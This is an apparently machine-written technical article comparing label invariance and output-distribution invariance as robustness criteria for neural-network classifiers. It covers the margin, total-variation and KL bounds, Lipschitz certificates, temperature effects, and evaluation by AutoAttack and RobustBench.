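# Label Invariance and Output-Distribution Invariance as Criteria for Classifier Robustness

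## The predicted label, the full output and two meanings of robustness

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a photograph "car" or "airplane", or a scan "tumour" or "no tumour". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. A well-known weakness of these networks is that a change too slight for a person to notice can make an accurate network assign the input to a different class. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a tiny perturbation.

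Some researchers call a classifier robust when small input changes leave its predicted label the same. Others mean that all the probabilities it assigns to the labels stay nearly the same. A classifier can meet either criterion and fail the other on the same input, so it matters which one a claim of robustness uses.

### From input to label

An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes an image classifier as a function that takes pixel intensities, computes a probability for each class and returns the label with the highest probability. In a typical network the probabilities come out of an intermediate step. The last layer produces one raw score per class, which can be any real number. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

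$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 1.946, 0.693 and 0, their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the softmax output is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The predicted label, or argmax, is the class with the highest score, here the first. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the logits and the probabilities give the same label. The classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its predicted label, here 0.70, and its margin is the gap between the top two logits, about 1.25.

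Only the differences between logits affect the softmax output. A toy network from Anderson and colleagues, with a single number as input and two classes, illustrates this. As the input goes from −1 to 1, the logits rise from (1, 2) to (4, 5), but the second stays exactly 1 higher than the first, so the softmax output stays at about (0.27, 0.73). Whether the output has stayed the same therefore depends on whether "output" means the probabilities or the logits. At input 2 the logits are (8, 6), and the predicted label has changed from the second class to the first.

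The toy network is robust in both senses if the inputs run from −1 to 1, but in neither if they run from −1 to 2. That range is the perturbation set, the input changes we judge robustness against. For images it is usually a ball, meaning all images within some distance $\epsilon$ of the original, but it can be any set. The ISO/IEC standard gives the example of all rotations of a car photograph by up to 5 degrees. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, use six mild operations, including blur, a brightness change and JPEG compression. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) explain in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that balls work less well for text, because the ball around a sentence's numerical encoding may contain no other valid sentence, whereas every point near an image is another image.

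### The two criteria

Write $x$ for the original input, $S(x)$ for its perturbation set, $\hat{y}(x)$ for the predicted label and $p(x)$ for the softmax output. Label invariance is the requirement that

$$\hat{y}(x') = \hat{y}(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

A violation is a label flip. Output-distribution invariance is the requirement that

$$d\big(p(x'),\, p(x)\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x),$$

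where $d$ is some measure of distance between probability distributions and $\delta$ is a tolerance. Label invariance needs no choice beyond the perturbation set. Output-distribution invariance also needs $d$ and $\delta$, and a classifier can pass at one tolerance and fail at a slightly smaller one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, set the two criteria side by side. One of their definitions keeps the label fixed near a point. Another keeps every class's confidence within a tolerance of its original value, and they judged it superior. (By "confidence" they mean the value of a class's output node, which need not be a softmax probability.)

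This literature uses its terms inconsistently, so a paper's formula is a safer guide to its meaning than the name it uses. Anderson and colleagues use "local robustness" for a requirement on the label, while Flinkow and colleagues use it for a limit on how far the output moves. The ISO/IEC glossary defines "stability" as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change, which on its own fits either criterion.

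### Four definitions from the verification literature

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, collected four definitions of robustness that researchers had been using, often without stating them. Each definition sets a condition that must hold for every $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Here $y$ is the true label of $x$ and $f$ is the network's output.

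- Classification robustness: $\arg\max f(x') = y$.
- Strong classification robustness: $f(x')_y > \eta$, a floor under the probability of the true class.
- Standard robustness: $\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert \le \delta$.
- Lipschitz robustness: $\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert \le L \, \lvert x' - x \rvert$.

Classification robustness expresses the label criterion, with the true label as the reference point. Strong classification robustness belongs with it, even though its formula sets a minimum probability $\eta$ for the true class. It uses a probability because argmax gives a training algorithm no gradient to follow. If $\eta$ is above one half, no other class can have a higher probability than the true one, so classification robustness follows. The researchers who introduced the condition used 0.52. If $\eta$ is below one half, classification robustness may not follow. For example, a true class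 with probability 0.45 meets a minimum of 0.40 but still loses to a class with 0.50. The condition also doesn't limit how much the true class's probability can change above the minimum, so it could go from 0.53 to 0.99 without violating a minimum of 0.52.

Standard robustness is output-distribution invariance, provided $f$ is the softmax output. Lipschitz robustness is stricter, because the output change it permits shrinks with the size of the perturbation. A network that satisfies it with constant $L$ also satisfies standard robustness with $\delta = L\epsilon$, since no perturbation in the ball is longer than $\epsilon$. The converse fails, because standard robustness allows the output to change by $\delta$ however small the perturbation.

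The label criterion has no direct Lipschitz version. As *The Price of Robustness* explains, a function that returns labels is discontinuous unless it is trivial, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The label changes abruptly at the boundary between classes, even where the probabilities change smoothly.

### The true label or the classifier's own answer

Classification robustness and standard robustness differ in both what they compare and the reference they compare it with. Classification robustness compares the label predicted after a perturbation with the true label, while standard robustness compares the network's full output after the perturbation with its original output. It is therefore easy to attribute a difference between them to the choice of labels or outputs when it comes from the choice of reference.

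Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguished three labels with which the prediction at $x'$ can be compared: the classifier's own prediction at $x$ (they call a mismatch a prediction change), the true label of $x$ (corrupted instance), and the true label of $x'$ (error region). The three comparisons agree if the classifier was right at $x$ and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. Both assumptions are reasonable for a correctly classified photograph and an invisible change to it. But if a small change alters the true label, a perfect classifier changes its prediction too, which is a failure under the first two comparisons and correct under the error-region comparison.

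The number of changes an attacker needs can differ greatly depending on whether the goal is to change a classifier's prediction or to make it wrong. Diochnos and colleagues analyzed the case where inputs are strings of random bits and both the true rule and the learned rule output "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 5 bits and the learned rule on 100. By their formulas, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, but at most 6 to make it wrong. Setting the 5 relevant bits to 1 changes the true answer to "yes", while the learned rule still outputs "no". This unchanged output counts as robustness under the prediction-change definition but as an error under the error-region definition, which Diochnos and colleagues recommend as the default.

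The error-region comparison usually can't be made in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, the perturbed points have no labels. The other two comparisons reward different behavior. A classifier that returns "car" for every input satisfies label invariance perfectly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that the failure rate can fall to zero when the reference is the classifier's own prediction, but never below the ordinary error rate when the reference is the true label.

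Robust accuracy, the most common measure in the field, is the share of test inputs whose predicted label still matches the true label under the strongest perturbation an evaluation finds. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) uses "robust" for a label that stays constant and "astuteness" for robust accuracy. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) deny that a "robustly wrong" prediction has any meaningful robustness.

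The same choice arises for the output criterion. One could require $f(x')$ to stay close to the true label, written as probability 1 for the right class. Casadio and colleagues advise against this because it penalises a network whose output is stable but wrong, and so mixes accuracy into a measure of robustness. Label invariance and output-distribution invariance, as defined above, both use the classifier's own original output as the reference, so they differ only in whether they compare the predicted label or the full output.

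### The worst perturbation or the average one

Both criteria say "for every $x'$", so a single bad perturbation is enough for a failure. Many evaluations relax this and measure how often a perturbation does harm. The gap can be enormous. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under AutoAttack, a battery of automated attacks, its accuracy was 0.0%. Under random uniform noise of radius 0.03, the inputs it had classified correctly stayed correct 97.64% of the time. Harmful perturbations existed for practically every image, and random noise seldom hit them. (At radius 0.12 the figure was 47.07%, so the noise was not harmless at every size.)

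Casadio and colleagues define three measures that apply to any of their four definitions. Constraint satisfaction is the share of inputs with no violation anywhere in the ball, which requires a proof to establish. Constraint security is the share for which a particular attack finds no violation. Constraint accuracy is the average share of randomly sampled perturbations that cause no violation. Li and colleagues take an intermediate position, counting an input as a failure only if the share of nearby points that violate the criterion exceeds a threshold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also takes an intermediate position, proposing robustness to most perturbations instead of all.

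Average-case measures can apply to outputs as well as labels. *gRoMA* (2023) measures the probability that two nearby inputs receive confidence scores within $\delta$ of each other for a given class, which is an average-case version of the output criterion. If one study reports an average over outputs and another a worst case over labels, the difference between average and worst case may explain most of their disagreement.

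Robust accuracy takes the worst perturbation for each input but then averages over the test set. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that a figure such as "90% robust accuracy" gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

### Two inputs

With the reference and the averaging fixed, the original question is easier to see. It needs a way to measure how far a distribution has moved, and two measures are common. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities:

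$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \lvert p_i - q_i \rvert$$

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no class in common. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit.

Suppose a perturbation changes the softmax output for input A from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). The absolute differences are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, and the total variation is half their sum, or 0.30. The KL divergence from the original to the perturbed output is 0.392 − 0.112 − 0.092, or about 0.19 nats. (KL is not symmetric, and the reverse divergence is about 0.20 nats.) The first class still has the highest probability, so the predicted label does not change, but the margin over the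 second class shrinks from 0.50 to 0.05.

The classifier's output for input B changes from (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) to (0.34, 0.36, 0.30), so the predicted label changes from the first class to the second. The total variation distance between the two outputs is 0.02, and the KL divergence is about 0.001 nats.

We apply Casadio and colleagues' definitions by assuming that each perturbation set contains only the original input and this one perturbed version, at a distance of 0.1. We also assume that the first class is the true one in both cases, and we measure output changes by total variation.

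| Requirement | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | holds | fails |
| Strong classification robustness, η = 0.52 | fails | fails |
| Standard robustness, δ = 0.10 | fails | holds |
| Lipschitz robustness, L = 1 | fails | holds |

Input B fails the strong version before anyone perturbs it, because its true class starts at 0.36.

A change in confidence alone is a poor substitute for either criterion. Kalita and Singh measure how much the top probability changes, regardless of which class has it, and they warn that a prediction can flip with almost no change in this measure. In input B, the prediction flips although the top probability is 0.36 both before and after the perturbation. This flip would correct an error if the second class were the true one.

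Casadio and colleagues give a similar pair of cases for a handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. One perturbation raises that probability to 91%, and the label stays the same. Another lowers it to 49%, and the label changes to 9. The label criterion therefore accepts a change of 40 percentage points but rejects a change of 2.

The two criteria therefore give opposite results for inputs A and B. The arithmetic is not in dispute, but the question remains which input the classifier handled robustly.

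## How probability changes and label changes constrain each other

Inputs A and B had opposite results because the top class initially led by 0.50 in probability for input A but by only 0.02 for input B.

Without a condition on that starting margin, neither criterion implies the other. For any tolerance $\delta$, however small, a two-class output can move from $(0.5 + \delta/2,\ 0.5 - \delta/2)$ to $(0.5 - \delta/2,\ 0.5 + \delta/2)$. The total variation is $\delta$, so output-distribution invariance holds, but the label flips. If the output instead moves from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.51, 0.49), the label stays the same, but the total variation is 0.48, so output-distribution invariance fails for any tolerance below that.

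### The smallest shift that can flip a label

Let $p$ be the original output, $q$ the perturbed one, $a$ the top class of $p$, and $m$ the gap between the top two probabilities in $p$. If the label changes, then

$$m \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}(p, q).$$

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves this for a language model's choice of next word, but the argument works for any two distributions. Suppose class $j$ has overtaken $a$, so that $q_j \ge q_a$. The runner-up in $p$ is at least as probable as $j$, which gives

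$$m \le p_a - p_j \le (p_a - q_a) + (q_j - p_j).$$

The first bracket is how much probability $a$ lost, and the second is how much $j$ gained. Both distributions sum to one, so the total loss across classes equals the total gain, and that amount is the total variation. Neither bracket can exceed the total variation, so the inequality follows. The label therefore cannot change if the gap between the top two probabilities is more than twice the total variation.

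The factor of 2 cannot be smaller, because moving $m/2$ of probability from the top class to the runner-up produces a tie at a total variation of exactly $m/2$. For input B, this means moving 0.01.

Input A shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Its total variation was 0.30, and twice that exceeds the gap of 0.50, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The label held anyway because the runner-up gained only half of the 0.30 that the top class lost. If the runner-up had gained all of it, the output would have been (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), and the label would have flipped with the same total variation. Whether the label flips therefore depends on which classes gain probability as well as on the total variation.

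Output-distribution invariance with tolerance $\delta$ in total variation implies label invariance only at inputs where the gap between the two highest class probabilities exceeds $2\delta$. A confidence of $c$ leaves at most $1 - c$ for the runner-up, so the gap is at least $2c - 1$, and any confidence above $0.5 + \delta$ is enough to guarantee that the label stays the same. With a tolerance of 0.10, every prediction made with more than 60% confidence keeps its label.

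Felicio also derives a version for averages, which is useful when the only available figure is a mean over many inputs. For any threshold $h$,

$$\text{flip rate} \le F(h) + \frac{2\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{h},$$

where $F(h)$ is the share of inputs with a gap below $h$ and $\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the mean total variation. Inputs with a small gap might all flip, which accounts for the first term. The others can flip only if their own total variation reaches $h/2$, and by Markov's inequality at most a share $2\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}/h$ of inputs can do that. If 5% of inputs have a gap below 0.2 and the mean total variation is 0.01, at most 15% of labels can change. This is a loose bound, and the compressed language models that Felicio measured stayed well below it.

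### The margin in logits

The same reasoning applies one step earlier in the network, before softmax. Let $\gamma$ be the logit margin and $\Delta$ the vector of changes in the logits. Kalita and Singh prove that a flip requires

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the displacement. If class $j$ overtakes class $a$, then $z_j + \Delta_j \ge z_a + \Delta_a$, and therefore

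$$\gamma \le z_a - z_j \le \Delta_j - \Delta_a \le |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_j| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2.$$

The last step uses the fact that $(u+v)^2 \le 2(u^2+v^2)$ for any two numbers $u$ and $v$. Bounding each of the two changes separately by the full length of the displacement would give a factor of 2. The smaller factor $\sqrt{2}$ suffices because a displacement that changes one logit by its full length leaves the other unchanged. Equality holds when the top logit falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount while the other logits stay the same.

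Unlike the probability version, the logit version is weakened by a change common to all the logits, which lengthens $\Delta$ without affecting the softmax output. When the logits of Anderson and colleagues' toy network go from (1, 2) to (4, 5), $\Delta$ has length 4.24. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 6, which exceeds the margin of 1, so the inequality does not rule out a label change. Subtracting the average change from every entry of $\Delta$ removes the common part, and the proof still holds because only the difference $\Delta_j - \Delta_a$ matters.

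Input A still has no guarantee after that correction, because its logit margin of 1.25 is less than $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of its corrected displacement (about 1.09), which is about 1.54.

### From the logits back to the input

To use the inequality on an input that nobody has perturbed yet, one needs a bound on $\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$ in advance. A Lipschitz constant $L$ for the logits provides it: a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ gives $\lVert \Delta \rVert_2 \le L\epsilon$, and no flip is possible as long as

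$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this radius as a certificate. For an input with A's starting margin of 1.25 and $L = 1$, no perturbation shorter than 0.89 would change the label; with $L = 10$, the radius would be 0.089.

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ applies when the size of a change is measured by Euclidean length. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the factor depends on the measure of size. If size means the largest change in any single coordinate, the factor is 2, because the top logit and the runner-up can both move by the full amount. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) gives both this case and the Euclidean one. If size means the sum of the absolute changes, the factor is 1, because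 the total is split between the two logits. The constant $L$ has to use the same measure of size, so one can't simply pick the smallest factor.

The certified distance is the largest that $L$ and the margin alone can guarantee. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ whose top two logits become equal at exactly that distance. In a real network, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is usually larger.

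In practice, $L$ is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but often one that is far too large. For a network trained without controlling $L$, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their computed bound was about 40 times the true global constant, which makes the certified radius about 40 times smaller than the true constant would give. Using a local constant near each input instead of the global one would enlarge the radius by an estimated factor of only 1.13, and the smallest perturbation an attack could find was an estimated 1.82 times larger still. These are estimates because the "true" constants came from the steepest gradients the search found. Brau and colleagues conclude that the theorem is of little use by itself, and that networks must be built with a known constant and trained for large margins.

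They also say that a certified model that is confidently wrong at an input stays confidently wrong nearby. This is slightly too strong, because the certificate guarantees only that the wrong label stays the same within the certified ball. The guaranteed margin at a distance $r$ from the input is $\gamma - \sqrt{2}Lr$, which falls to zero at the edge of the ball, so the model may have lost most of its confidence there.

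A known Lipschitz constant also limits the change in the probabilities. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that softmax at least halves the length of any change in the logits, where earlier work had usually assumed only that it doesn't lengthen it. So the output satisfies

$$\lVert p(x') - p(x) \rVert_2 \le \tfrac{1}{2} L \epsilon,$$

whatever the margin. Take $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The probability vector can move by at most 0.05 in Euclidean length at every input, but the label is safe only where the logit margin exceeds 0.141. Input B is a case that such a network could produce. Its probability vector moves by 0.028, within the limit, and its logit margin is only 0.057, so the label has no protection.

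Kalita and Singh avoid using $L$ when the perturbations come from a fixed list, such as their six image operations. For each image in a calibration set, they record $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest logit displacement that any listed perturbation causes. With 999 images and an error level of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these values. They certify a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold. If the new image and the calibration images come from the same source, the probability that the new image is certified and its predicted label changes under a listed perturbation is at most 5%. The procedure needs no true labels and no perturbed copies of the new image, but the guarantee covers only the listed perturbations, not every point in a ball.

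### The largest shift an unchanged label allows

In the other direction there is much less to prove. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recalls a useful identity: total variation equals one minus the overlap of the two distributions,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = 1 - \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i).$$

With $K$ classes, the top class has a probability of at least $1/K$. If the same class is on top before and after, the overlap is therefore at least $1/K$, and the total variation is at most $1 - 1/K$. The total variation can get arbitrarily close to this limit when the output goes from near certainty to an almost even spread with the original class still slightly ahead.

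The ceiling is 0.5 with two classes, 0.9 with ten, and 0.999 with a thousand. So with a thousand classes, the probabilities can change by almost any amount while the label stays the same.

A minimum confidence is more informative. If the same class keeps a probability of at least $\eta$ throughout, the overlap is at least $\eta$ and the total variation is at most $1 - \eta$. Strong classification robustness, with its minimum of 0.52, therefore limits the total variation between the original and the perturbed output to 0.48, which is a loose bound.

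KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the label doesn't change. Suppose the original output is (0.51, 0.49) and the second class's probability falls to one in a million. The first class is still the predicted label, but the divergence from the original to the new output is about 6.1 nats. It grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero.

### Why a small KL divergence can hide a flip

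Researchers often report KL divergence, so it helps to have a guarantee in those units. Pinsker's inequality provides the link:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The proof of Pinsker's inequality that Canonne follows begins with two outcomes, where the inequality follows from the fact that $x(1-x)$ is never more than one quarter. For more classes, one groups those that lost probability into one outcome and those that gained it into another. This leaves the total variation unchanged and cannot increase the KL divergence, so the two-outcome result carries over.

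Pinsker's inequality and the total-variation bound together imply that the label cannot change if the KL divergence is below $m^2/2$. For input A this threshold is 0.125 nats, and the actual divergence was 0.19, so again there is no guarantee. Canonne mainly criticizes Pinsker's inequality for being uninformative once KL exceeds 2, and recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which stays below 1 for any finite KL. This criticism doesn't matter for labels, because the gap $m$ is at most 1. Only total variations below one half can therefore rule out a label change, and in that range Pinsker's inequality is the stronger of the two.

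One can do somewhat better by skipping total variation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, worked out the smallest Rényi divergence at which the top class can change. Rényi divergences are a family with a parameter $\alpha$, and KL is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) notes in restating the result. Taking that limit gives

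$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \ge -\ln\!\big(1 - (\sqrt{p_{(1)}} - \sqrt{p_{(2)}})^2\big)$$

for any $q$ with a different label, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest original probabilities. The threshold for input A rises from 0.125 to 0.164 nats. Its divergence in this direction, from the perturbed output to the original, was 0.20, so it still misses.

The $m^2$ in the Pinsker threshold points to something more general about KL. When the logits shift by $\Delta$, each probability is multiplied by $e^{\Delta_i}$, and all of them are then rescaled to sum to one. Substituting this into the definition gives an exact formula,

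$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\Delta}\right] - \mathbb{E}_p[\Delta],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average over classes weighted by $p$. Expand the first term for small $\Delta$. Its linear part is $\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta]$, which cancels against the second term, and what remains is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta).$$

Variance is quadratic in the shift, so halving the shift divides the divergence by four. The logit margin changes by $\Delta_a - \Delta_j$, which is linear in the shift. Felicio explains that KL divergence is smallest when nothing changes, so it has no first-order term, whereas the change in the margin does.

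Suppose a two-class classifier has a logit gap of 1. If the gap falls by 0.1, a tenth of the margin, the total variation is 0.020 and the KL divergence is 0.0010 nats. If it falls by 0.2, the total variation roughly doubles to 0.041, but the KL divergence roughly quadruples to 0.0041 nats.

A KL tolerance that looks strict may therefore be quite permissive about label changes. By Pinsker's inequality, a limit of 0.001 nats allows a total variation of up to about 0.022, so it doesn't guarantee the label of any input whose top two class probabilities differ by less than about 0.045. The inequality is almost exact for two classes with nearly equal probabilities, so labels can change at gaps close to that threshold.

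Averaging KL divergence over inputs weakens the constraint further, because two evaluations with the same average can allow very different numbers of label flips, depending on how evenly the change is spread. Suppose 100 inputs each have a divergence of 0.0002 nats. The mean total variation can then be as high as 0.01. If one input instead has a divergence of 0.02 and the other 99 have none, the mean divergence is the same, but the mean total variation can be at most 0.001.

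### Temperature

Softmax probabilities depend on a free scale parameter, the temperature $T > 0$. Dividing all logits by $T$ before applying softmax changes the probabilities but keeps the classes in the same order. With two classes and a logit gap of $g$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$ (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025).

Suppose a perturbation reduces the gap from 2 to 1. Three classifiers that differ only in the scale of their logits then give these outputs:

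| Logits | Gap, before and after | Top probability, before and after | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 4 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.622, 0.562 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| As they are | 2, 1 | 0.881, 0.731 | 0.150 | 0.067 |
| Multiplied by 4 | 8, 4 | 0.9997, 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

All three classifiers choose the same class before and after, and they would agree with each other on every other input too. With a tolerance of 0.10 in total variation, only the middle one fails. The shift is smaller when the logits are small, because both outputs stay near an even split, and when they are large, because both outputs are close to certainty. Nair's bound scales with the logits, so it reflects only the smaller shift at small logits. It limits the total variation to 0.0625 in the top row, which is close to the actual figure, and to 1 in the bottom row, which total variation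 can never exceed anyway.

Temperature can even reverse which of two inputs looks less stable. Let one input's gap fall from 2 to 1 and another's from 8 to 4. At $T = 1$ the first moves by 0.150 and the second by 0.018. At $T = 4$ the first moves by 0.060 and the second by 0.150. (With three or more classes the confidences themselves can change order: *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* has a pair at 0.576 and 0.512 that becomes 0.411 and 0.428 when $T$ goes from 1 to 3.)

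The Lipschitz certificate for the label does not depend on the temperature $T$. Dividing the logits by $T$ divides both the margin $\gamma$ and the Lipschitz constant $L$ by $T$, so the radius $\gamma/(\sqrt{2}L)$ is unchanged.

At a high enough temperature $T$, any classifier with bounded logits passes any positive output tolerance. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, recall that the output becomes uniform as $T$ grows and concentrates on the top class as $T$ approaches zero. The toy network's label flips when its logits go from (4, 5) to (8, 6). The total variation between the two outputs is 0.61 at $T = 1$ but 0.0075 at $T = 100$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the predicted label approaches 1 for every output without a tie, so the total variation between two such outputs approaches 1 if their labels differ and 0 if they agree. For any fixed pair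 of inputs without ties, the output criterion therefore reduces to the label criterion in this limit.

One could try to remove the arbitrariness by agreeing on a temperature. The usual method is to fit $T$ on labelled data so that the probabilities predict the true labels as well as possible. This tends to make confidence match how often the classifier is right. But the fitted value depends on the data, and Mattei and Loureiro show that the method can fail, because the best temperature is zero if the classifier makes no mistakes on the fitting set. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a prediction. Some nonlinear methods use a second network to set a separate temperature for each input. Two classifiers related in that way can agree on every label while their probabilities respond quite differently to the same perturbation.

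## The case for judging robustness by the predicted label

Because rescaling the logits never changes a label, anyone who judges a classifier by its labels can ignore their scale.

Many systems also act only on the predicted label. A spam filter of this kind either moves a message to the spam folder or leaves it in the inbox. If an attacker's edit lowers the probability of spam from 0.99 to 0.70, the message still goes to the spam folder. If the edit lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49, the message reaches the inbox. For such a system, input B is a failure and input A is not, even though A's probabilities changed much more.

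The argument extends to some systems that do use confidence. If a hospital sends every scan with confidence below 0.80 to a radiologist, we can treat "send to a radiologist" as one more label and apply label invariance to the hospital's decisions. This doesn't work when people use the probabilities for purposes nobody listed in advance.

Testers who judge robustness by the predicted label need to agree on the perturbation set, but not on a distance between output distributions or a tolerance. They can also search for a label flip without seeing any probabilities, which matters when a company exposes only its model's answers. The RayS attack searches this way, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn in *RobustBench* that it tends to overestimate robustness. A search that uses only labels can prove that a classifier is fragile, but failing to find a flip is weak evidence that it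 is robust.

### From the nearest misclassified image to a leaderboard

The label criterion goes back to the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the shortest change $r$ that produces it:

$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

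Here $f$ returns a label, and the last condition keeps every pixel value in its valid range. The exact problem is hard to solve, so they minimized a weighted sum of the length of $r$ and the network's loss for label $l$, and adjusted the weight until the label changed. The loss is continuous, so it gave the search a direction, but the label decided whether the search had succeeded. (They had described the expectation that failed in terms of probability: a network should give a high probability to the correct class at every point near a training image.)

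They found such a perturbation for every image they tried. One network made no errors on its training set of handwritten digits, but got all of them wrong after changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet about half of them kept the right label.

Later work mostly set a limit on the size of the perturbation and counted how many images could be misclassified within it. The usual tool was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever the perturbation exceeds the limit. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to find adversarial images to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, which is minus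 the logarithm of the true class's probability.

Cross-entropy is a problem because it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant doesn't change the labels, but the true class's probability rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found nearly the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 defense, and the attack became much more effective once they divided the logits by a constant. So rescaling leaves a classifier's true robust accuracy unchanged but can distort the measured value.

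They proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $y$ is the true class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. A common factor cancels, and so does a common shift. The loss is positive only when the label is wrong.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a variant of the new loss that targets chosen wrong classes. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

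RobustBench turned this test into a public leaderboard with fixed perturbation sizes. For CIFAR-10 the main limit is 8/255, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail to produce a wrong label. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, RobustBench also reports the lower figure. It excludes randomized classifiers and a few other designs that make attacks fail without making the classifier more robust.

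Attacks can miss perturbations that change the predicted label, so robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true value. Croce and colleagues note that certificates give lower bounds, which are often much too low.

### What evaluations measured in 2025 and 2026

The predicted label is still the standard criterion for robustness. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) says that reports on a new robust model usually give two numbers, its ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under an attack such as AutoAttack. Of the 186 models he collected from RobustBench, the most robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 classified 93.6% of unperturbed images correctly and 75.28% under attack. In 2021 the top robust accuracy on that leaderboard was 66.56%.

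Other recent work starts from the same ranking. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests its tools on the top ten CIFAR-10 models in a March 2026 leaderboard snapshot. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), a study of human and machine vision, uses four classifiers selected for their high accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best of the four had an accuracy of 79.7% on ordinary images and 62.3% under AutoAttack at a limit of 4/255.

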